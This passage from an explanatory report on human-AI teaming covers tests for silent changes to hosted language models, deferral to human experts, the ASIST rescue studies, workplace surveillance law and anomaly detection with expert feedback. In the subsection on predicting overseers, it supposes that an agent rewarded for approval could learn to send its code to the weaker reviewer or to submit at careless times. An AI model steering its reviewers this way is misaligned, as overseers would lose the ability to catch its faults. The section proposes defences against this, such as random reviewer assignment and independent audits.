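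Three other models in the 2025 audit were no longer available through the same route a year later. Providers said they gave anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and the French company Mistral each gave three months instead of their usual six.

### Detecting a change from the answers

A team can test for changes without any help from the provider. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples. The procedure goes as follows:

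1. Choose a fixed set of prompts that resemble the team's work, and keep all settings the same.
2. Collect several answers to each prompt while the system is working well.
3. Later, collect the same number of answers again.
4. Calculate how similar the answers are within each sample and between the two samples.
5. Shuffle the answers between the samples many times and repeat the calculation, to see how large a gap chance produces.
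6. Raise an alarm if the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. This sets the false alarm rate at 5%.

The gap is

*D* = (similarity within the old sample) + (similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (similarity between them)

where each similarity is an average over pairs of answers. If nothing has changed, old and new answers resemble each other as much as they resemble their own group, and *D* is close to zero.

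Suppose a prompt has a one-word answer. The old sample is yes, yes, yes, no, and the new one is yes, no, no, no. If a matching pair counts as 1 and any other pair as 0, the average similarity is 0.5 within each sample and 0.375 between them, so

*D* = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25

Of the 70 ways to divide these eight answers into two groups of four, 34 give a gap at least this large, so the result is no evidence of a change. With 40 answers in each sample and the same proportions, fewer than one in 10,000 random divisions would give such a gap.

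For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions where two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, their test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against reduced precision and hidden watermarks. It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected further training more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training used code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

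In summer 2024, they then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, spending less than $1 on each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. At a 5% false alarm rate, chance alone would flag one or two. The providers may have changed their systems since then.

A 5% false alarm rate is too high for a daily test, because a team would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. At 0.1%, the team could expect about one false alarm every three years, but it would need more answers to detect the same change.

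Partial rollouts are even harder to detect. If a share *s* of requests goes to a changed system, the true value of *D* is *s*² times what it would be if every request did. At 16%, *D* is about one thirty-ninth as large, and at Anthropic's initial 0.8% it is less than one fifteen-thousandth as large. Random sampling is unlikely to detect a difference that small, but a server label on every response would reveal the change immediately.

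Newer methods need less data. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some APIs report for each token. With a one-token prompt and a one-token answer, this method can detect even a single step of further training. But many APIs do not provide these probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this requirement by searching for prompts on which two possible next tokens are tied for first place. They then sample at a low temperature, a setting that makes the model favour its top choice more strongly. If one token's score is ahead of the other's by Δ and the temperature is *T*, the leading token's share of the answers between the two is

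1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/*T*))

When two tokens are tied, each appears half the time. If an update gives one token a lead of 0.2, its share rises to only 55% at a temperature of 1, but to 88% at a temperature of 0.1. At the lower temperature, a few dozen one-token answers may be enough to detect a very small change. Chauvin and colleagues report that their method costs 30 times less than existing ones, and that they found suitable prompts for most of the services they tested.

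An agent's choice of tools can change, as well as the text it writes. *AgentProv* (2026) therefore gives an agent standard tasks with several possible tools, measures how often it chooses each tool, and compares the results with an earlier record.

All of these tests show that a system has changed, but not whether it is worse or why. They can also miss changes that the test prompts don't trigger. Providers' terms may also prohibit the tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that might cover benchmarking.

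### Pinning, logging and re-validation

The simplest remedy is pinning, which means calling a fixed snapshot instead of an alias. Pinning takes almost no effort at first, but the team has to track retirement dates and switch before the provider withdraws the snapshot. The provider can also usually still change other parts of the system. According to Facchini, even Anthropic's promise of stable snapshots excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

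A content hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, is stricter because in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed package this way and keeps old ones available, so a tester can later request exactly the package they evaluated. This is only useful if the host runs the package that the hash identifies. A team could also hash its own system prompts, tool descriptions and document collections, even when a provider hides the rest of the system.

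Every log entry should record the model name requested, the name returned, and the versions of the parts the team controls. This takes little storage and can't be done afterwards, as the gap in the GPT-4.1 study shows. People also need this information while they work. A display could show the version and the date of its last change, and highlight them only if something has changed since the operator's previous shift.

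Handover notes can include observations that a log can't capture, such as "new version since noon, seems worse at handwritten forms". They take a few minutes per shift and would also show when two colleagues are using different versions.

Before a planned switch, the team should run the new version on a stored set of its own cases. Badagi and colleagues recommend treating prompts as specifications of the system's behaviour and retesting them whenever the model changes. Most of the work is keeping the cases up to date and judging the answers. Even if a new version makes no mistakes on 300 representative cases, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time.

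### Pinning and safety fixes

Pinning can leave people exposed to a flaw that the provider has already fixed. A customer pinned to the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 would have kept it after OpenAI withdrew it from everyone else, although a customer pinned to an earlier snapshot would have avoided it.

Whether to wait depends on the cost of the flaw and the risk of the update. Suppose a flaw costs $1,000 a day and testing the fix takes five days, so waiting costs $5,000. The update has a 2% chance of breaking something else at a cost of $200,000, and testing would catch 80% of such problems. The expected saving from testing is

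0.02 × 0.80 × $200,000 = $3,200

so the team should install the fix immediately and test it afterwards. If testing took only two days, waiting would be better. Fast tests therefore resolve much of the conflict, and a team without them has a weaker case for pinning.

Providers can also repair some parts of a system while leaving others unchanged. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter and the same weights. A provider can install such a filter for every customer at once, including those who have pinned the model. But a filter can also disrupt a team's work, for example by blocking a legitimate medical question. Customers therefore need to know when the filter changes, even if they can't refuse the change.

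### Rules on planned changes and logs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new review before a manufacturer makes a significant change to a medical device. For devices that use AI, guidance that the FDA finalized in December 2024 lets the manufacturer instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but it must hold back any update that fails the planned tests. A company whose device relies on another firm's hosted model would struggle to make such a plan work, because it can't commit to changes that someone else controls.

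The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning in use. Changes that the provider defined at the initial assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. When the Act's high-risk rules take effect, these systems will also have to log events automatically to help identify risks and substantial modifications. Providers and the organizations using the systems will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not explicitly require every log entry to name the version, but logs without it would be poorly suited to identifying risks and modifications.

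Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms such as "substantial modification" give too little guidance on changes to prompts, filters and routing. They propose that a large shift in capabilities should trigger a full re-evaluation, measurable drift on a fixed set of prompts should trigger updated documentation, and any component change should go into a disclosed log within a set time. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrative. They warn that a provider could keep its answers stable on the test prompts while its system drifted elsewhere, and suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders a secret set.

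## The AI's model of the people it works with

The people on a team change, just as its software does. Shifts rotate, new employees replace experienced ones, and the same operator has less attention to spare at four in the morning than at ten. An AI that treats them all alike will tell people things they already know and send hard cases to whoever is logged in. Dietterich wanted the AI to model each colleague's strengths, reason about what its users know, and detect misunderstandings and failures of communication. In his 2021 talk, he added that it should predict the team's behaviour well enough to recognize when something is unusual.

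### What the model has to contain

| What the AI tracks | Example | What this lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The operator has not opened the second alarm | Tell people what they lack without repeating the rest |
| Expertise | One radiologist reads children's X-rays much better than another | Send a problem to the right person |
| Attention | The operator is already handling three faults | Hold back a message that can wait |
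| Communication | An engineer has reported a room as unsafe, and a colleague is walking into it | Notice a misunderstanding or a message that never arrived |

Expertise changes slowly, so the AI can estimate it from past results. Knowledge and attention change by the minute, and the AI usually has to infer them from what people do. Say it has warned an operator about a stuck valve and thinks there is a 70% chance that she read the message. People who have read such a warning open the bypass within a minute 90% of the time. People who haven't read it do so 20% of the time, for other reasons. A minute passes and the bypass is still closed. By Bayes' rule,

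P(she read it) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.23

so the AI should repeat the warning. But perhaps a technician has told her that the bypass is out of service. Then she has a good reason to leave it closed, and the calculation mistakes a well-informed person for an ignorant one. Simply asking her would settle the matter in a few seconds. Inference is worth the trouble mainly when people are too busy to answer.

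Misunderstandings are harder to detect because the people involved often don't know they have one. In one machine-learning team that Lindley and colleagues studied, members believed they shared an objective but had subtly different ideas of its priorities and of what would count as success. They often discovered these differences only at the next meeting. Agents made this worse because they produced more work than any one person could follow and had no way to check it against what the team intended.

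### Choosing between the AI and two experts

Deferral means that the AI passes a decision to a person who is better placed to make it. For a given case *x*, it should hand over to person *j* when

*p*ⱼ(*x*) − *c*ⱼ > *p*_AI(*x*)

Here *p*ⱼ(*x*) and *p*_AI(*x*) are the estimated chances that the person and the AI will get this case right, and *c*ⱼ is the penalty for asking the person, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If several people pass the test, the case goes to the one with the highest *p*ⱼ(*x*) − *c*ⱼ.

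A hospital AI that reads chest X-rays might have two radiologists it can consult. The generalist is usually free, but the children's specialist is in demand, so interrupting her disrupts more work.

| | Right on children | Right on adults | Cost of asking | Net value, children | Net value, adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Generalist | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
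| Specialist | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The AI should send a child's X-ray to the specialist and a typical adult's to the generalist. If it is 99% sure about an easy adult case, it should decide the case itself, because even a generalist who never made a mistake would score only 0.98 after the penalty for asking.

Suppose instead that the AI stores a single accuracy figure for each radiologist. If 70% of their past cases were adults, the generalist averages 0.93 and the specialist 0.88. The AI therefore sends every child to the generalist, who makes 150 errors per 1,000 children where the specialist would have made 50. The AI can also misjudge its own accuracy. If it learned mostly from adult X-rays and estimates its accuracy on children's X-rays at 0.90, it will keep those cases and make 200 errors per 1,000. That mistake is worse because no radiologist sees the X-rays.

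Separate figures for children would solve the first problem, but they require a lot of data. With 100 graded children's X-rays from each radiologist, chance variation alone would lead the AI to choose the wrong radiologist about one time in six. It would then stop sending children's X-rays to the specialist and get no new results to correct its estimate. To avoid this, it has to send her one occasionally, even when it estimates that the other radiologist would do better.

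The penalty for asking also changes during the day. When the specialist has a long queue, her penalty might rise from 0.08 to 0.15. Her net value for a child's X-ray then falls to 0.80, and the X-ray should go to the generalist even though he is less accurate.

### Training a system to defer

The simplest systems hand over a case whenever the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, regardless of who receives it. That wastes effort on cases the person finds just as hard. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues included the person's likely errors in the quantity that training minimizes, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits them with introducing this form of the learning-to-defer problem. Madras and colleagues found that this approach could make the combined decisions more accurate and less biased, even when the person was biased.

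Some later systems train the AI and the deferral rule together, so that the AI can concentrate on the cases people find difficult. Others keep an existing model unchanged and train only a router, which assigns each case to the model or to a person. The second design suits an organization that rents its model and can't retrain it.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) states the router's problem in terms of cost. Expert *j* costs

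*c*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) = (loss from the expert's error) + *β*ⱼ

where *y* is the right answer and *β*ⱼ is a fixed fee for asking. (The fee was *c*ⱼ in the X-ray example.) The router should pick the expert with the lowest expected cost, but it is difficult to train for this directly. A small adjustment to the router usually changes none of its choices, so the cost stays the same and the training method gets no hint about which way to go. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. In this version, each expert gets a weight of *C*₀ − *c*ⱼ on each training example, where *C*₀ is the largest possible cost. With *C*₀ at 1.1, a specialist who was right for a fee of 0.08 gets a weight of 1.02, and an AI that was wrong for free gets 0.1. Training then pushes the router towards the specialist on cases like that one.

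A surrogate is consistent if the router's decisions approach the best possible ones as the surrogate approaches its minimum. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published a consistent surrogate for one expert in 2020. Two years later, Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick showed that its estimates of the expert's chance of being right were poorly calibrated and might not even be valid probabilities, and proposed a version that corrected this. The flaw matters for a team because people may want to read those estimates as well as act on them. Researchers have since extended both methods to several experts.

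Consistency guarantees a result only with unlimited data, and the data are expensive. Standard training requires every expert's judgment on every example, so 10,000 X-rays and five radiologists require 50,000 readings. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses this by controlling how often the system consults each expert during training. Staff turnover is also a problem, because a router trained on last year's radiologists has no information about a new one. In 2024, Dharmesh Tailor and colleagues trained a system on a population of experts so that it could adapt to a new one from a few examples.

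In the scientific team that Lindley and colleagues observed, an agent's analysis could need checks from more than one specialist, so the assumption above that one expert is enough does not always hold. People also passed on code that showed what the agent had done but often not why, which made it harder for the next person to check.

### AI advisers in simulated rescues

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the largest attempt so far to build AI that models a team. Its programme, Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), used search-and-rescue missions in the video game Minecraft. ASU News (2024) reports that researchers at Arizona State University collected data from 1,160 games.

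In the first study (Huang et al., 2023), 57 people, each playing alone, searched a damaged building for 24 lightly injured victims, worth 10 points each, and 10 badly injured victims, worth 30 points each, who died after five minutes. A third of the players learned these values and what a beeping victim detector meant, a third learned only the values, and a third learned neither. AI agents and human observers then tried to infer which training each player had received and which victim the player would rescue next.

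| | Inferring the training | Predicting the next rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Three human observers, average | 62% | 67% |
| Three AI agents, range | 64–80% | 70–96% |

Guessing would identify a player's training correctly a third of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because their developers reported their results and because the agents had event logs and survey answers, while the observers had only video that they could not replay. Players' behaviour also did not always show what they knew. One player with neither kind of training rescued only badly injured victims in the first five minutes, and an observer wrongly concluded that the player knew the value of those victims.

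The third study tested whether such inferences help a team. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind in artificial social intelligence* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports on 113 teams of three, each with a medic, an engineer and a transporter. Each role had information the others needed. For example, only the engineer's map showed which rooms might collapse and trap someone. Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser, and 84 had one of six AI advisers built by different research groups. The AI advisers could not carry victims or see undiscovered ones. They saw what each player did and had in view, inferred what the player knew and intended, and sent text messages. In one message, an adviser told a player who seemed to need help with a critical victim to ask their teammates.

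Bendell and colleagues compared 53 teams that had scored either high or low on both task skills and teamwork in earlier tests. The type of adviser had no significant overall effect on the mission score (*p* = 0.38), but its effect depended on the team (*p* = 0.019). Weak teams scored higher with an AI adviser than with none, and gained about as much from the AI as from a human. Strong teams may have done slightly worse with an AI. Teams with no adviser also lost more time to players getting trapped.

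The gain for weak teams is encouraging, but the groups without an AI adviser had only 29 teams in total, even before the researchers narrowed the sample. All six advisers also received the same information about the players, so the experiment can't show that modelling people's beliefs caused the gain. A program that sent well-timed reminders might have helped as much.

The content of the messages probably mattered. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, sorted the messages by type and found that 30% were encouragement and only 3% contained information that a teammate could use. In one mission, the adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. Teams scored higher when a larger share of their messages contained information (a correlation of 0.32) and lower when a larger share was encouragement (−0.24). Struggling teams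 may have received more encouragement, so the correlation doesn't prove that encouragement lowered scores. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, found that teams that got more of one adviser's reminders about map markers placed fewer of them. The paper reports many such comparisons, with few teams per adviser, so some of the results are probably flukes.

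Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, returned to the same study but looked only at what team members said to one another. They sorted 222 missions into eight communication patterns, whose average scores ranged from 421 to 635. Their method identified a mission's eventual pattern from the first tenth of its transcript 47% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the most common pattern. This is easier than forecasting a score, because the opening is part of the transcript that defines the pattern. Still, the result suggests that an AI could spot a team in trouble early without understanding the task.

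They also found that all six AI advisers changed how teams communicated, compared with having no adviser, while the human adviser made no significant difference. After messages from the University of Southern California's adviser, moves to better patterns exceeded moves to worse ones by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the human adviser. One of the researchers had helped build that AI adviser. For each of the other five AI advisers, moves to worse patterns slightly exceeded moves to better ones. Teams without an adviser never fell into the worst pattern, which the researchers attributed to an uneven share of good teams. But they judged team quality from conversations during the missions, when the advisers were already sending messages, so the advisers may have caused part of the difference.

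### What language models track about a collaborator

The ASIST advisers were built for one game, but a language model works with all kinds of people. The usual evidence that it can model them comes from written false-belief tests. In the classic version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. Language models now often pass such tests, but the stories state exactly what each character saw. At work, nobody tells the model what each colleague has read, and it also has to act on its answer.

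In 2025 Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguished predicting a partner's behaviour from adapting to it. Strong open models could predict well with some prompts, but struggled to adapt even to a partner with a very simple strategy. Also in 2025, Omar Shaikh and colleagues analysed logs of real conversations and found that language models began a clarification about a third as often as people did and made follow-up requests about a sixteenth as often. Early failures of this kind predicted later breakdowns in the conversation.

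GPT-4.1 showed the same weakness in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues. Lindley and colleagues cite further work in which models cleared up an ambiguous word but missed that the user had a different task in mind. People also contribute to the problem by giving AI models little feedback, which is often poor.

Newer models may do better. The habit of not asking may also come partly from training, in which case developers could change it. An earlier study by Shaikh's group found that training models on people's preferences between answers made them less likely to check that they had understood. Researchers could more directly test what a model tracks by adapting SAGAT, the freeze test of awareness. They would ask the AI what each colleague knows and check its answers with those colleagues.

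### Watching for complacency

The third lesson that Dietterich drew from high-reliability organizations is that the AI should monitor the human team for threats to reliability. His list includes complacency, overconfidence, reduced attention, "bullheadedness" and hubris, and he expected that better AI would be able to detect them. (What it may do about them is a separate question of authority.)

Some traits of an operator, such as complacency, are very hard to measure. An operator who accepts 99% of an AI's recommendations could be complacent, or the AI could be right 99% of the time. The organization can distinguish the two by planting errors in the recommendations and counting how many she catches. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see. If an operator catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her observed detection rate is 60%, but with so few trials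 the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The organization also has to make sure that a planted error she misses never takes effect.

Nobody has a comparable test for hubris. Reading it from a face would be unreliable, because a large 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that facial expressions are a poor guide even to basic emotions such as anger. The rarity of hubris would also make most warnings wrong, as with face recognition in a crowd. If operators are complacent on 5% of shifts, and a detector catches 90% of those shifts but also flags 10% of the others, only 32% of its warnings will be correct.

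The best reply is for the AI to monitor what people do rather than judge their character. It can report that nobody has opened the pressure log for six hours without assuming that anyone is complacent, and the team can check whether the report is true. This gives up part of what Dietterich wanted, since a team can follow every routine and still be overconfident.

### Surveillance and the law

A detailed model of employees can also be used for surveillance. The ASIST advisers had the players' survey answers, and according to *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (2025), the dataset includes measures of anger and anxiety from before the missions. Those players were volunteers, but employees can't refuse so easily, and a manager might use similar records to decide on pay or dismissal. That would discourage the honest reporting that high reliability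 depends on, because a nurse who expects an admitted mistake to lower her expertise score has a reason to keep quiet. Many airlines partly address this problem by analysing data from routine flights under agreements that hide pilots' identities and restrict punishment. But a router that sends cases to named people can't work from anonymous data, so the employer would have to promise not to use the router's scores for discipline, and staff would have to believe that promise.

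Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion and gives the example of systems that detect it in pilots and drivers, so a camera that notices a controller falling asleep is outside the ban. Using a camera to detect overconfidence would be much harder to justify. Its owner could invoke the safety exception, but the Commission reads that exception narrowly and says it doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work.

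Other rules can still apply to monitoring that avoids biometric data. The Act lists as high-risk any AI that allocates tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. A task router that learns what each worker is good at could easily qualify. Once the high-risk rules take effect, employers will have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system.

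### Predicting overseers and steering them

An AI that can predict which reviewer will catch a fault can also predict which one will miss it. Suppose an agent writes code and chooses between two reviewers, one who catches 90% of faults and one who catches 60%. If training rewards the agent whenever a reviewer approves its work, it may learn to prefer the second reviewer, which raises the share of faults that get through from 10% to 40%. It could also learn to send requests late on a Friday, when reviewers may be less careful. An agent with a good model of its reviewers could learn either habit from the reward for approval, without planning to deceive anyone.

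An AI with no model of its overseers can't tell which messages an operator needs, and it might send her too many alarms. It might also pick up people's habits anyway from its conversations with them. A better precaution is to let a separate system, with no stake in approval, choose the reviewer. Staff should also be able to see and correct what the AI has recorded about them, which would expose some errors and make it harder to exploit their weaknesses unnoticed.

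If the agent does choose its own reviewers, the organization can assign one request in ten to a reviewer picked at random and have an independent expert look for faults that reviewers missed in either group. If the reviewers the agent chose miss more faults in work of similar difficulty, that would be a reason to stop letting it choose. The random assignments would also keep producing results for reviewers whom the agent had underrated and stopped consulting.

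## Anomalies and how people and AI detect them together

Engineers can't write an alarm for a fault nobody has imagined, so high-reliability teams look for anything they wouldn't expect from their understanding of the system. Software can do something similar by measuring the error in its own predictions.

### Surprise as a score

Dietterich scores each new observation by its surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it beforehand:

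surprise = −log P(next observation | last observation and action)

With natural logarithms, an observation of probability 0.2 has a surprise of 1.6, and one of probability 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. The surprises of independent observations add up because their probabilities multiply. Four or five such readings in a row, each with a probability of 0.2, are therefore about as surprising as a single reading of probability 0.001, although none would stand out alone.

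A reading can have a high surprise score even when nothing is wrong. If a gauge can show 1,000 equally likely values, every reading has a surprise of 6.9. A detector therefore has to compare each score with the average surprise the model predicts for normal operation.

A low surprise score can also be wrong. The storage tank stays 82% full because its outlet valve, which is supposed to be open, is stuck. Each reading is ordinary on its own. If the valve is recorded as open, the model might give a steady level a probability of 0.01, for a surprise of 4.6. If someone has wrongly recorded the valve as closed, the model predicts a steady level and may give it a probability of 0.95, for a surprise of only 0.05, even though the valve is still stuck.

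Automation can also keep a reading normal while the situation behind it gets worse. Dietterich's example is Colgan Air Flight 3407, which crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009. According to his slides, the autopilot was compensating for ice on the aircraft, and the pilots did not know this until it handed back control. The official investigation put more weight on the crew's failure to notice the falling airspeed and the captain's wrong response to the stall warning. On either account, the altitude the autopilot was holding gave no sign of trouble, but an alarm on how much the autopilot was compensating might have. Dietterich considers existing methods too local. They mostly check whether a reading is out of range or two vehicles are too close, and he wants software that projects the whole system many steps ahead.

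### Outliers, errors and novelties

An outlier is a case that lies far from the rest of a data set, but it is not necessarily a mistake. An error is a wrong reading or decision, and errors can be very common. A novelty is something of a kind new to the model, such as the first delivery of a new chemical, and it may be harmless.

Papers define "outlier" and "anomaly" differently. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017), which Dietterich co-wrote, uses "outlier" for anything improbable under a model and "anomaly" for a case that a different process produced. *SNAD* (Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues, 2026), an overview of an astronomy project, uses "outlier" for whatever the software flags and "anomaly" for an object of scientific interest. It cites an earlier study in which 68% of the outliers turned out to be faulty data. Software can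 find improbable cases, but someone still has to decide whether they matter. Das and colleagues call the cases that matter to the expert "true anomalies."

### Isolation forests

Much of the research on combining detectors with experts builds on the isolation forest, a method from 2008. It uses random cuts, which separate unusual cases quickly because they are few and lie apart from the others. To build one tree, the program takes a random sample of cases, picks a feature at random, such as temperature, and cuts the sample at a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values. It repeats this on each part until every case is alone.

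Suppose five temperatures are 40, 41, 42, 43 and 90 degrees. The first cut isolates the 90 if it lands above 43, which has a probability of

(90 − 43) / (90 − 40) = 94%

Isolating the 42 takes a cut on each side of it, usually after another cut has removed the 90, so most trees need at least three cuts. The program builds many trees, often 100, and averages the number of cuts for each case. It scores a case as more anomalous when the average is lower.

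Dietterich's group compared eight detection methods on a large collection of benchmarks, and the isolation forest performed best. Dietterich warned that images and video remained difficult because they contain so many separate measurements.

### Active Anomaly Discovery

An isolation forest has no information about which oddities an expert cares about. Active Anomaly Discovery (AAD), which Das and colleagues introduced in 2016 and applied to isolation forests a year later, learns this from the expert's verdicts:

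1. Score every case, with all parts of the detector counting equally.
2. Show the expert the case with the highest score.
3. Record the verdict, which is either "anomalous" or "normal".
4. Adjust the weights of the detector's parts so that confirmed anomalies score above a cut-off and normal cases score below it.
5. Rescore everything and show the next case, until the expert runs out of time.

In a hypothetical plant, three detectors each score cases from 0 to 10. An engineer has time to look at three cases.

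| Case | Temperature | Flow | Vibration | Total at first | Total after the first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot Monday | 9 | 2 | 2 | 13 | 8.5 |
| Hot Tuesday | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Stuck valve | 1 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 10.5 |
| Leaking seal | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Monday's heat comes up first, and the engineer marks it as normal. Temperature contributed most to that score, so the program halves the weight of the temperature detector. The stuck valve moves to the top, and the engineer confirms it as a real fault. The program leaves the weights unchanged because the valve already ranks where it should, but later adjustments will have to keep it there. The leaking seal comes next, so the engineer has found both faults in three checks. In the original order, she would have spent two of those checks on hot afternoons and found only the valve.

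AAD replaces the halving rule with an optimization. It leaves the trees unchanged and treats each region they define as a small detector with its own weight. Let *q* be the cut-off, which Das and colleagues set so that about 3% of cases score above it. An anomaly that scores below *q* incurs a penalty of *q* − score, and a normal case that scores above *q* incurs a penalty of score − *q*. AAD looks for weights that keep these penalties small, counting the average penalty on anomalies 100 times as heavily as the average on normal cases. It also penalizes weights that are far from the equal weights it started with.

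Asking a person to judge the top-ranked case finds faults early and, according to *Active Anomaly Detection via Ensembles* (2018), is also an efficient way to improve the detector. The highest scores lie close to the boundary between anomalous and normal, where a person's verdict resolves uncertainty. The paper also notes that slightly wrong weights produce many false positives in a large dataset.

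Rathinavel, Muralidhar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Irregular Network Activity with Adversarial Learning and Expert Feedback*, chose a different question to put to the expert. Their detector runs each case through a neural network many times, with a random part of the network switched off each time. If 13 of 20 runs label a case anomalous, its uncertainty is

1 − 13/20 = 0.35

and the expert sees the most uncertain cases. They consider AAD unsuitable for wireless networks, where the volume of data is very high, because its success depends on how many rounds of feedback a team can afford. Their own method may get more out of each verdict, but it spends the expert's time on doubtful cases while the likeliest faults wait. A control room would probably want some of both.

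### Results on benchmarks and in astronomy

Das and colleagues tested AAD on eight public datasets, which included medical tests and network attacks. The datasets ranged from 1,191 to 286,048 cases, of which about 1% to 7% were anomalies. A simulated analyst judged 60 cases in each of the four smaller datasets and 100 in each of the larger ones, and the researchers averaged ten runs. With feedback, AAD never did worse than the plain forest. It found significantly more anomalies in most of the datasets, and sometimes twice as many. The simulated analyst looked up the right answer, so the test leaves out the doubts and mistakes of a real analyst. On one of the smaller datasets, an update with 100 verdicts took about 40 seconds, which would be slow for a control room.

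Astronomers have since tried the method with real experts. *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues, 2019) applied it to light curves, which record how an object's brightness changes over time. Two supernova specialists investigated every candidate from a real catalogue of 1,999 objects. For a larger simulated dataset, the program read the answers from a file.

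| Dataset | Candidates examined | True anomalies, random choice | True anomalies, isolation forest | True anomalies, AAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 145 | 3 | 11 | 117 |
| Real catalogue | 40 | 2 | 6 | 11 |

The advantage was far smaller on real data but still useful. Yet AAD's eleven finds in the real catalogue included only one of the forest's six. The forest's other five included three exceptionally bright supernovae, and AAD showed the experts none of them. Five of AAD's finds belonged to the same rare, faint type of supernova, and another looked odd at least partly because of bad measurements. With so few candidates, chance could explain some of this. But Das and colleagues also saw AAD concentrate on regions where it had already found anomalies, so a team that relies on feedback may find more of one kind of trouble and miss another.

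By 2026 the method was in use on live data. *Anomaly detection in Fink* (Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that sorts alerts from a telescope survey in California. The survey can produce hundreds of thousands of candidates in a night, and Fink sends the ten most anomalous to experts through a messaging app. In its first year the service's isolation forest found 33 supernovae, 30 of which nobody had reported. Most of them stood out because the survey happened to have taken its reference picture of that patch of sky while the supernova was shining, so later pictures seemed to show that something had disappeared.

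By January 2026, 31 volunteers had also given Fink about 1,500 thumbs-up or thumbs-down verdicts, which the team used to retrain a version of the forest with AAD. All the volunteers who judged eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that regularly block each other's light, considered them normal, and most of these objects dropped out of the top ranks after retraining. The volunteers disagreed about most other classes. Dwarf novae, which are stars with repeated outbursts, were the most common class among both the objects they marked anomalous and those they marked normal.

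The Fink team plans to train a separate model for each expert. That suits astronomers, who are looking for different things, but it would suit a safety team less well because each person would see fewer problems from outside their own speciality. According to the SNAD overview, a supernova specialist may overlook an odd feature in a pulsating star that a specialist in such stars would recognize at once. A majority vote could therefore overrule the only person who understood the case. The safety team could instead rank a case highly if even one qualified person considers it anomalous, though this would produce more alerts.

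### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Dangerous faults are often even rarer than the wanted people in the Welsh police's crowds. Suppose one event in 10,000 is bad, and a detector catches 99% of bad events but also flags 1% of ordinary ones. A million events then produce

100 × 0.99 = 99 real alerts

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alerts

share of alerts that are real = 99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

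Only about one in 100 of the roughly 10,100 alerts is real. At three minutes each, checking them all would take about 505 hours. Catching every bad event would add only one real alert, so a better detection rate would barely change the share of alerts that are real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

The team could run a second detector on the alerts from the first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 98 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain. Two programs that read the same sensors are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

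Fink limits the number of alerts to ten a night instead of setting a threshold. This keeps the load manageable however noisy the data are, but on a night with twenty real discoveries the experts would see at most half of them. That is acceptable in astronomy, but an operator in a chemical plant would need some way to see that the list had filled up with serious cases.

### Alarm fatigue

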